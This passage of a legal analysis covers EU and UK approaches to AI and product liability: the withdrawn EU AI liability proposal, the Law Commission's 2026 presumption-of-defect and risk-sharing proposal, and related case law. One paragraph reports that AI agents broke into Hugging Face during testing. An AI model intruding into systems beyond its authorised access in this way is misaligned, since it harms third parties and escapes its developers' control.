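For high-risk systems, Article 4(4) barred the court from presuming the link if the defendant showed that the claimant could reasonably obtain enough evidence and expertise to prove it. If the bank had kept Nadia's data and let her expert rerun the application without the shopping information, she would have had to prove the link herself. This is sensible because the rerun would show fairly directly whether the data mattered. The exception also gave companies a reason to keep good records and open them to claimants. But the proposal, like the 2024 directive, did not say whether courts should consider the cost of an expert.

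For systems that were not high-risk, the presumption of a causal link would have applied only if the court found it excessively difficult for the claimant to prove causation. The claimant would not have had to explain what made the system hard to understand. For people who used AI privately, the presumption would have applied only if they had materially interfered with the system's operation, or had failed to set its operating conditions when required and able to do so.

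In every case the defendant could rebut the presumption, for example by showing that its fault could not have caused the damage.

### What Nadia would still have had to prove

Even with the presumption, Nadia would have had to prove that the rejection cost her €3,000. The bank might show that it would have charged her as much as the other lender did, or that she had turned down a cheaper offer.

Nadia would also have needed a national law that compensates purely financial loss. French law often does, but German law generally does so for negligence only if the defendant broke a law meant to protect people like the claimant. A German court might therefore have awarded her nothing, even if it accepted that the bank was careless and that this was why she didn't get the loan.

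If the bank and the developer had followed all the rules and the system had still made a bad decision, Nadia would have had no claim, because the proposal presumed fault only when a defendant disobeyed a court order. A claimant who can rely on strict product liability doesn't have to prove fault.

A discrimination claim would have been easier, because EU law already requires a business to disprove sex or race discrimination in access to services once a customer has shown facts that suggest it. The proposal allowed member states to keep or adopt rules more favourable to claimants, so it would not have changed this rule.

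### The 2019 expert group and missing logs

Nadia's claim would have been much harder to prove if the bank's system had never recorded which data it used, because Article 3 covered only evidence at the defendant's disposal. Article 4's list of developers' breaches also did not include failing to build in logging, although a developer might have been at fault for failing to correct a system that lacked the required logs.

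In November 2019 the Commission's own Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies had recommended a stronger rule, "logging by design". Devillier, a member of the group, explains in the presentation *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* that producers would have to equip a technology to record information where this was appropriate and proportionate. Whether logging met this test would depend on the type and size of the risk, the availability of other ways to gather the information, technical feasibility and cost.

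If the log was missing or the victim could not get reasonable access to it, the group wanted courts to presume that "the condition of liability to be proven by the missing information is fulfilled", as quoted by Out-Law, a legal news service. This is closer to a rebuttable presumption, because the victim must first show that the record should have existed, though CR-online calls it a reversal of the burden of proof.

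This proposal usefully matches the presumption to the gap in the evidence. If the bank's system should have recorded its inputs and did not, the court would presume that the bank had used irrelevant data. In another case, the court might presume a defect or a causal link from the missing log. The 2024 product liability directive adopted a narrower version, which presumes only a defect and only where a law already requires the log.

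The expert group's rule could also have helped Ida St. John's estate, because a court could have decided that her Toyota should have recorded software failures even if no statute required it. But a manufacturer would not know for certain what to record until a court had ruled on a similar product. The four factors give some guidance, but reasonable engineers could still disagree about them.

### A half-measure or needless overlap

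The Commission chose rebuttable presumptions, which it called the "least interventionist tool", partly because of a public consultation that received 233 responses. Consumer organisations, citizens and academics strongly supported strict liability with compulsory insurance, while most businesses thought strict liability disproportionate and warned against completely shifting the burden of proof. The Commission planned to reconsider strict liability after five years.

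Some critics thought this did not go far enough. CEPS (2025), a Brussels think tank, called the approach "overly cautious" because it only complemented national laws and overlooked generative AI and the many companies involved in building an AI system. The European Parliament's *AI liability directive* reports that a September 2024 study by the Parliament's research service recommended including general-purpose AI and eventually replacing the proposal with a regulation covering all software. According to Linklaters' *Tackling AI liability*, the study also recommended letting some claimants obtain disclosure by showing only that they had suffered damage and that an AI system was involved. Nadia would then not have had to make her suspicion plausible before seeing any evidence.

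A later study for the Parliament, published in July 2025, found that neither the proposal nor the new product liability directive dealt adequately with high-risk AI. It called for strict liability (Inside Privacy, *European Parliament study recommends strict liability regime for high risk AI systems*).

Other critics thought the proposal duplicated existing law. The Parliament's Internal Market Committee called it "premature and unnecessary" in May 2025 and recommended rejecting it. According to Euronews (2025), members who favoured withdrawal argued that product liability law and the AI Act already protected consumers. This is largely true of physical injuries from defective products, but not of cases like Nadia's, because product liability does not cover her loss and a fine under the AI Act would not compensate her. The better argument is that national law already allowed such claims, so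 the proposal would have changed only how people proved them.

Companies would still have faced 27 different laws under the proposal, because it left the definitions of fault and damage to national law and let countries be more generous to claimants. This weakened the case for it made by Axel Voss, a German centre-right member who led the Parliament's work on it. He said that it would harmonise the law, and complained of "27 different liability laws", according to Stieffatre's *Directive on AI liability still a long way from achieving unanimity*.

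### The withdrawal

In February 2025 the Commission announced in its annual work programme that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement". It promised to assess whether to make another proposal or choose a different approach, according to ITPro's *The EU just shelved its AI liability directive*. Voss called the decision a "strategic mistake". The political groups' coordinators on the Internal Market Committee also wanted to keep the proposal on the agenda, Kroet (2025) reported that month in *Lawmakers reject Commission decision to scrap planned AI liability rules*. Three months later, however, the committee recommended rejecting the proposal.

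The Commission formally withdrew the proposal on 6 October 2025. The Parliament could have challenged the withdrawal in court, but its Legal Affairs Committee decided against it on 3 December, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament’s Legal Affairs Committee rejected proposal for legal action*. Baker McKenzie (2026) notes that national law therefore still governs fault-based claims over AI.

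### The dispute of October 2026

AI liability came up again on 22 October 2026, when a European Parliament debate on global AI governance divided the parties that support Commission President Ursula von der Leyen. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that Alex Agius Saliba of the Socialists and Democrats called the withdrawal "a big mistake" and urged the Commission to bring the directive back. Kim van Sparrentak of the Greens wanted a liability act that also covered the testing and development of AI. Arba Kokalari of the centre-right European People's Party opposed new rules, arguing that the AI Act already provided a full rulebook.

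Kokalari's party was divided. Voss, also a member, proposed an international inspection system that would include liability requirements (Soares, 2026, *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*). He and the Socialist Brando Benifei had earlier asked the Commission to revive the directive in an updated form (Agence Europe, *MEPs Axel Voss and Brando Benifei want European Commission to resurrect AI*).

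The liberal Renew group has taken a less definite position. One of its members, Svenja Hahn, supported the withdrawal in April 2025 because she thought existing product liability and national laws were enough (Euronews, 2025). Diego Solier of the right-wing European Conservatives and Reformists also supported it. In November 2026 Renew held a seminar on chatbots and children, where Megan Garcia spoke about her son's death. Renew Europe's *When AI chatbots harm children, who is responsible?* (2026) raises the question of how easily families can obtain redress but does not call for a new directive.

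Van Sparrentak's demand concerns a gap that the 2022 proposal would have only partly filled. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, says that neither the public nor European businesses are fully protected when AI companies' experiments cause harm. Product liability does not cover a company's own losses, and a developer can defend itself by proving that it never put the model on the market.

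The 2022 proposal would have let a company claim damages, but its disclosure rule, Article 3, covered only high-risk systems, and the AI Act generally does not apply to research and testing before a system reaches the market. A company harmed by a break-in during such testing would therefore have had to prove the developer's carelessness without that rule.

Jozef Síkela, who spoke for the Commission in the October debate, said it had supported the directive but that national governments had shown "a big reluctance" to proceed. He said the AI Act and the new product liability directive already covered certain aspects of liability. The Commission has not announced a replacement.

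## The UK proposal: presume the defect or share the loss

The United Kingdom left the EU in January 2020, so neither the 2024 directive nor the withdrawn proposal applies to the country as a whole. The Consumer Protection Act 1987, which implemented the 1985 directive, still governs product liability there. The Act leaves the burden of proof on the injured person, and no statute presumes a defect. In October 2026 the Law Commission, the independent body that recommends changes to the law of England and Wales, proposed a presumption of defect for the hardest cases. It also proposed a way for the company to pay for only part of the loss, which neither EU text includes.

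### Proving a defect by elimination

English judges decide civil cases on the balance of probabilities, so a claimant has to show that a defect is more likely than not, but she does not have to identify the exact defect. In *Ide v ATB Sales* (2008), the handlebar of a mountain bike broke while its owner was riding off-road. Either the handlebar had failed and caused him to fall, or he had lost control and the fall had broken it. The trial judge rejected the second explanation and accepted the first. The Court of Appeal upheld the decision, although nobody had identified the exact flaw in the handlebar. It reasoned that when neither of two competing explanations is improbable, a judge who rejects one can usually accept the other.

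This resembles the American malfunction doctrine, but it works only if the list of explanations is nearly complete. The House of Lords, then the highest British court, had shown why in a 1985 case about the *Popi M*, a ship that sank in calm water. The owners said a submarine must have hit it, while their insurers blamed wear and tear. The trial judge thought a submarine very unlikely but wear and tear even less likely, so he decided for the owners. The House of Lords reversed the decision because a judge who finds every explanation improbable can hold that nobody has proved the cause, in which case the party with the burden of proof loses.

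Suppose a judge thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a driver pressed the wrong pedal, a 10 per cent chance that the software failed and a 40 per cent chance that something else happened. If footwell video then rules out the wrong pedal, the chance of a software failure rises only to 20 per cent. The other 80 per cent covers unidentified causes, which help the driver only if they lie inside the car. The handlebar case left no room for other possibilities, because the handlebar must have broken either before the fall or during it.

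In *Hufford v Samsung* (2014), the rival explanation defeated the claim. A householder blamed a fire on his fridge-freezer. The judge accepted that he could prove a defect in general terms, without naming the faulty part, but found that the fire had started outside the appliance.

### A hip that might have been no worse

In *Hastings v Finsbury Orthopaedics* (2022), a Scottish case under the same Act, the claimant lost despite having statistics about many patients. In 2009, John Hastings received an artificial hip in which metal moved against metal. Such hips shed tiny particles that can damage the surrounding tissue, and some patients need a second operation to replace the hip. Both sides accepted that shedding metal was not in itself a defect. The question was whether people were entitled to expect this hip to be no worse than existing hips made of other materials.

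Hastings argued that surgeons' worries about metal-on-metal hips, this model's withdrawal from the market, and warnings about it from the manufacturer and the regulator were enough to establish a defect unless the manufacturer answered them. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. The warnings rested on early figures for repeat operations, and when statisticians examined those figures more carefully, they found no reliable evidence that this hip did worse than the alternatives. Without that evidence, the worries and the withdrawal did not show that this model was defective.

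The insurer AOK had won the German pacemaker case largely on the strength of the manufacturer's own warning letter. An expert in that case confirmed the abnormal risk, whereas in *Hastings* better analysis undermined the warnings. The ruling also allows new evidence to help either side. *A Practical Guide to the Consumer Protection Act* (2022), by the barristers' chambers 2TG, explains that a court judges how much safety people could expect at the time of supply, but may use everything now known to decide whether the product was that safe.

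A presumption of defect could have reversed the result in this case on the same evidence. Figures that are too uncertain to show that a hip is worse than others may also be too uncertain to show that it is no worse.

The Law Commission notes that few cases have been reported under the Act, and that these suggest "significant evidential hurdles" for claimants in complex technical disputes. The small number of cases is some evidence that claimants face difficulty, although it may also reflect companies settling claims they expect to lose.

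### Presuming that the computer was right

At common law, English courts presume that a mechanical device was working properly at the relevant time unless there is evidence that it was not. This presumption favours whoever relies on the device. Judges developed it for devices such as speedometers and breath-testing machines, and later applied it to computers.

A 1984 statute set a stricter rule for criminal cases, requiring prosecutors who relied on a computer record to show that the computer had been operating properly. In 1997 the Law Commission recommended repealing it, partly because proving that a complicated system had worked properly was burdensome. Parliament repealed it in 1999, which left the common law presumption in place. In the same period the Post Office was installing Horizon, a Fujitsu computer system, in its branches.

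When Horizon showed a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office demanded the money from the sub-postmaster, the self-employed person who ran the branch. It prosecuted hundreds of them for theft, fraud or false accounting. Sub-postmasters could in theory rebut the presumption with evidence of a fault, but the Post Office and Fujitsu held that evidence, including a log of known errors. A sub-postmaster who knew only that the figures looked wrong could rarely produce anything that a court would accept.

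The Post Office won in the civil courts too. In 2007 it won about £26,000 from Lee Castleton, a sub-postmaster in Bridlington who represented himself. The judge held that Castleton had to prove the accounts wrong because he had signed them, and concluded that Horizon had been working properly. Castleton also had to pay about £321,000 in costs.

More than 500 sub-postmasters sued together and obtained far more of the technical records, and in 2019 a High Court judge found that bugs in Horizon could create false shortfalls. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021. It said the Post Office had "effectively sought to reverse the burden of proof" by insisting that Horizon was reliable, since the defendants then had to show that no money was missing. In 2024 Parliament quashed hundreds of the remaining convictions by statute.

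The presumption was only part of the problem. The Post Office also failed to investigate and to disclose what it knew, which would have been unfair under any rule of evidence. But the presumption made those failures advantageous, because a party that does not have to prove its computer reliable gains nothing from looking for faults.

In 2020, a group of lawyers and computer scientists, including Paul Marshall, Peter Ladkin and Stephen Mason, suggested a replacement for the presumption. Anyone relying on a computer record would first disclose the system's known faults, error logs and audits. If these raised a real doubt, that party would have to prove the record reliable. From January to April 2025, the Ministry of Justice took evidence on changing the presumption, but only for criminal trials. A reform limited to those trials would not affect a claim over a car or a medical app.

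In such a claim, the manufacturer usually relies on the computer. If the Gangneung crash had happened in England, the court would have started by presuming that the car's event data recorder was accurate, even though its reading came from the engine computer the family blamed. The family's road test might have been enough to rebut the presumption, but they would still have had to prove a defect.

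### The proposal of October 2026

Under the Law Commission's proposal, a claimant facing "exceptional evidential difficulties" could benefit from a rebuttable presumption that the product was defective. The company could try to disprove the defect, or it could accept the presumption and pay part of the damages under the risk-sharing mechanism. The presumption covers only the defect, so a claimant whose illness might have another cause could still fail to prove causation.

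The proposal would also cover more products. According to Legal 500, software can currently count as a product under the Act when it is built into a physical object. The Law Commission would include software and AI systems however a company supplies them, as well as the design features of social media and other online platforms. This would make it much easier to bring Ruth's insulin app, which ran on the company's servers, under the Act. The Commission would keep the existing defences but adapt them for digital products.

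The condition resembles the EU's "excessive difficulties", but the adjectives differ in meaning. A difficulty is excessive if it is more than a claimant should have to overcome, even if every claimant faces it, but it is exceptional only if most claimants do not face it. An English judge who took "exceptional" literally might help the first patients injured by a dosing app but refuse later ones, because unexplained outputs would no longer be unusual. A better test would compare the claimant's difficulty with that of proving a fault in an ordinary product, such as a kettle.

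In its *Product Liability Terms of Reference* (2025), the Law Commission undertook to balance "business confidence and innovation against consumer and third-party protection", and observed that insurers need to be able to price the risks of new technology. Many rules would fit those aims, but an English reformer would have good reasons not to simply copy the EU's presumptions.

English courts already commonly require parties to disclose documents that damage their own case, and can sometimes order disclosure before a claim begins. Article 9 of the directive would therefore change less in England than it did in Germany, where the change was considerable.

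The standard of proof is a more important reason to share the loss. In England, as in Ireland, the EU's presumption for excessive difficulties would add almost nothing if "likely" means more than 50 per cent. A presumption can make a difference in England only if it helps people who cannot show that a defect is more likely than not. Some of them will have been hurt by sound products, so the more people the presumption helps, the more often companies will pay for defects that never existed. Sharing the loss would reduce what companies pay in those cases.

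### One hundred claims

Suppose 100 people sue the same manufacturer for £100,000 each after accidents that nobody can explain. In 40 cases the product was defective and caused the harm, and in the other 60 the user made a mistake. No evidence distinguishes the two groups. A court that knew the truth would award £100,000 to each of the 40 claimants harmed by a defect and nothing to the rest, £4 million in total.

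Under the present law, all 100 lose because none can prove a defect. Under a presumption that the manufacturer cannot rebut, all 100 win. Under proportional payment, each receives 40 per cent of the damages. The total error in the table is the sum of the damages that people with a genuine claim fail to receive and the damages that other people receive without being owed them.

| Rule | Total paid | Underpaid to the 40 | Overpaid to the 60 | Total error | Wrong awards |
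|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No recovery | £0 | £4 million | £0 | £4 million | 40 |
| Full recovery | £10 million | £0 | £6 million | £6 million | 60 |
| 40 per cent recovery | £4 million | £2.4 million | £2.4 million | £4.8 million | 100 |

Proportional payment gets the total right because 100 payments of 40 per cent cost the same as 40 full payments, but it pays every claimant the wrong amount. The 40 claimants whose product was defective each receive £40,000 of the £100,000 they were owed. The other 60, whose product was sound, were owed nothing but receive £2.4 million of the £4 million paid.

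The ordinary rule also produces a smaller total error than sharing does. For any proportion *p* of genuine claims, the error as a fraction of the sum claimed is *p* when everyone loses, 1 − *p* when everyone wins, and 2*p*(1 − *p*) when everyone receives the proportion *p*. The last figure is never lower than the smaller of the other two. A court that wanted only to minimise the amount of money in the wrong hands should therefore award each claimant everything or nothing, depending on which side is more likely to be right.

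The case for sharing is that one error of £100,000 can be worse than ten errors of £10,000. Somebody who can no longer work may lose her home if she receives nothing, while £40,000 may let her keep it. If courts square each error to give large ones more weight, sharing produces the lowest total. In units of £100,000, the squared errors add up to 40 when everyone loses, 60 when everyone wins and 24 when everyone receives 40 per cent.

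Sharing could also give the manufacturer more reason to make its product safe, depending on how courts set the share. Suppose the manufacturer could eliminate all 40 defects for £3 million. Under the present law it pays nothing for them, so it saves nothing by acting. If the share follows the true rate of defects, its bill falls from £4 million to zero and the improvement is worth making. If the share is fixed at 40 per cent, the 60 people who made mistakes still receive £40,000 each, so the bill falls only to £2.4 million and the manufacturer would spend £3 million to save £1.6 million.

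Even under full recovery, the manufacturer would fix the product, because doing so would cut its bill by £4 million, from £10 million to £6 million. But it would still be paying £6 million for its customers' mistakes, and might stop selling a useful product as a result.

### Finding the right share

The 40 per cent figure depends on knowing what proportion of the products were defective. Real courts would have to estimate that proportion in the cases where evidence is hardest to find. If the true proportion were 20 per cent and a court used 40, the manufacturer would pay for twice the harm it had caused.

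The proportion can also change once people know about the rule. Proving a defect is expensive, which discourages weak claims as well as good ones. If an unexplained accident were enough for a £40,000 payment, another 100 people whose products were sound might sue. With the share still at 40 per cent, the manufacturer would pay £8 million for £4 million of harm from defects. Cutting the share to 20 per cent would bring the total back to £4 million, but the people hurt by a defect would receive £20,000 each instead of £40,000. The condition of exceptional difficulty therefore has to exclude claimants who lack evidence because their product was sound.

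A judge could instead estimate the probability in each case. This would reward claimants who have good evidence and remove the need for a single figure. But it would lead to appeals over whether the figure should be 35 or 45 per cent, and English judges have generally avoided assigning probabilities to past events. A fixed share is cruder but easier to predict and insure.

The balance-of-probabilities standard creates another oddity. A manufacturer would be most willing to offer proportional payment when nobody knows the proportion, even though such payment is easiest to justify when the proportion is known. If the manufacturer could prove in court that only 40 per cent of such accidents resulted from a defect, it would have shown that each product was probably sound, so it would rebut the presumption and pay nothing. It has a reason to share the loss only when it cannot prove such a figure,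 or when the claimant's own evidence is better than average.

### Which companies would choose to share

If the company can choose, it will pay a share of the damages only when it expects that to cost less than fighting. For example, if the share is 40 per cent, the company can settle a £100,000 claim for £40,000. Ignoring legal costs, a company with an 80 per cent chance of rebutting the presumption expects to pay £20,000 if it fights, so it fights. A company with a 50 per cent chance expects to pay £50,000 if it fights, so it pays the £40,000.

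A company that has almost no chance of rebutting the presumption also prefers to pay £40,000, because it would otherwise expect to pay nearly £100,000. That may be fair if the company has no evidence because the machine is opaque even to its engineers, but it is unfair if the company knows that the product was defective, because it then pays less than half of what it owes.

Disclosure reduces this danger. If the company's files reveal a defect, the claimant can prove it without the presumption and recover everything. The company should therefore have to disclose its evidence before it decides whether to share the loss. A court could also withdraw that option from a company that had destroyed or withheld records. Otherwise, a company could hide evidence of a defect and pay for only part of the loss, as if the goldsmith in *Armory v Delamirie* had been allowed to keep a fine jewel and pay only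 part of its value.

When an accident is truly unexplained, the option benefits both sides. The claimant receives some compensation, where the present law would give none. The company pays £4 million on the 100 claims, instead of the £10 million it would pay under a presumption it cannot rebut. Both sides also avoid paying for months of expert work on a question that may have no answer.

### Earlier attempts to divide the loss

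English courts have usually refused to award damages in proportion to probability. The leading example is *Hotson v East Berkshire Area Health Authority* (1987). A boy of 13 fell from a tree and injured his hip, and the hospital failed to diagnose the injury for five days. He developed a permanent disability. The trial judge found a 75 per cent chance that this would have happened even with prompt treatment, and awarded him a quarter of the full damages, £11,500 out of £46,000. The House of Lords overturned the award. It held that, on the balance of probabilities, the fall had made the disability inevitable before he reached the hospital, so the law recognised no loss from the delay.

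The courts made an exception for workers who developed mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, after several employers had carelessly exposed them to it. Nobody could tell whose asbestos had caused the disease. In *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002), the House of Lords held the employers liable for having increased the risk. Four years later, in *Barker v Corus*, the Lords decided that each employer should pay only in proportion to the risk it had created. Some employers had gone out of business without insurance, so many families would have lost part of their compensation. Within three months Parliament restored full liability for mesothelioma, allowing a victim to recover full compensation from any one responsible employer.

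The California Supreme Court divided liability among manufacturers in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). The claimants' mothers had taken DES, a drug meant to prevent miscarriage, which many companies made to the same formula. Decades later, the daughters could not find out which company had made the pills that harmed them. The court held that each defendant should pay a share of the damages equal to its share of the market, unless it proved that it could not have made those pills.

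In both the asbestos and the DES cases, the uncertainty was about which of several wrongdoers or suppliers had caused the harm. Every claimant deserved compensation from somebody, and market shares provided a figure that did not depend on a judge's impression. When nobody knows whether a product was defective, some claimants deserve no compensation, and there is usually no comparable figure. *Hotson* is the closer precedent, and the boy lost that case. Legislation could depart from that ruling, but Parliament's quick reaction in 2006 suggests that it may object to seriously ill people receiving only a fraction of their damages.

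### Responses and next steps

The consultation is open until 14 January 2027, and the Law Commission expects to publish its final recommendations late that year. The government and Parliament would then decide whether to act on them.

The main interests had taken positions before the proposal appeared. The law firm Freshfields, answering an earlier questionnaire in 2025, warned that overly dramatic reforms in favour of claimants would burden businesses and make the UK less attractive for investment. The Association of Personal Injury Lawyers (APIL) said in its response to a separate consultation on product safety that the present law is too favourable to businesses and manufacturers. Risk-sharing could disappoint both sides. Businesses may dislike paying anything for a product that nobody has shown to be defective, while claimants' lawyers may object to clients being offered 40 per cent when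 an unqualified presumption would have secured the full amount.

The government already plans to build on the review. In its budget of 28 October 2026, it promised to consult in 2027 on who should be liable for cyber breaches (Martin, 2026, *UK to look at making software companies liable for cyber breaches*). The hacking of Jaguar Land Rover in 2025 cost the British economy an estimated £1.9 billion. Companies cannot claim compensation under the 1987 Act for a halted production line, so a new regime for such losses would need its own rules on who must prove that the software was insecure.

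### Northern Ireland

Unlike the rest of the UK, Northern Ireland remains subject to certain EU laws on goods, including the 1985 product liability directive, under the Windsor Framework, the agreement between the UK and the EU on trade there. References to a directive listed in the framework normally extend to its replacement. The law firm CMS, in *Product Liability reform*, expects Northern Ireland to adopt the 2024 directive by the EU's deadline of 9 December 2026. Legal 500 says only that the directive "may be implemented" there, subject to the operation of the framework.

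If it is, two people injured by the same model of insulin pump could face different rules in Belfast and Liverpool. The presumption for excessive difficulties would probably add as little in Belfast as in England. But the Belfast patient could rely on the directive's presumptions for disobeyed disclosure orders and missing logs, while the Liverpool patient would still have to persuade the judge to draw an adverse inference.

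The Law Commission's review covers only England and Wales, and its proposals would not remove this difference. Under them, a manufacturer might be able to settle a claim over an unexplained overdose in Liverpool for part of the damages, while a Belfast court applying the directive would award the patient either nothing or full compensation, reduced only for the patient's own mistake.
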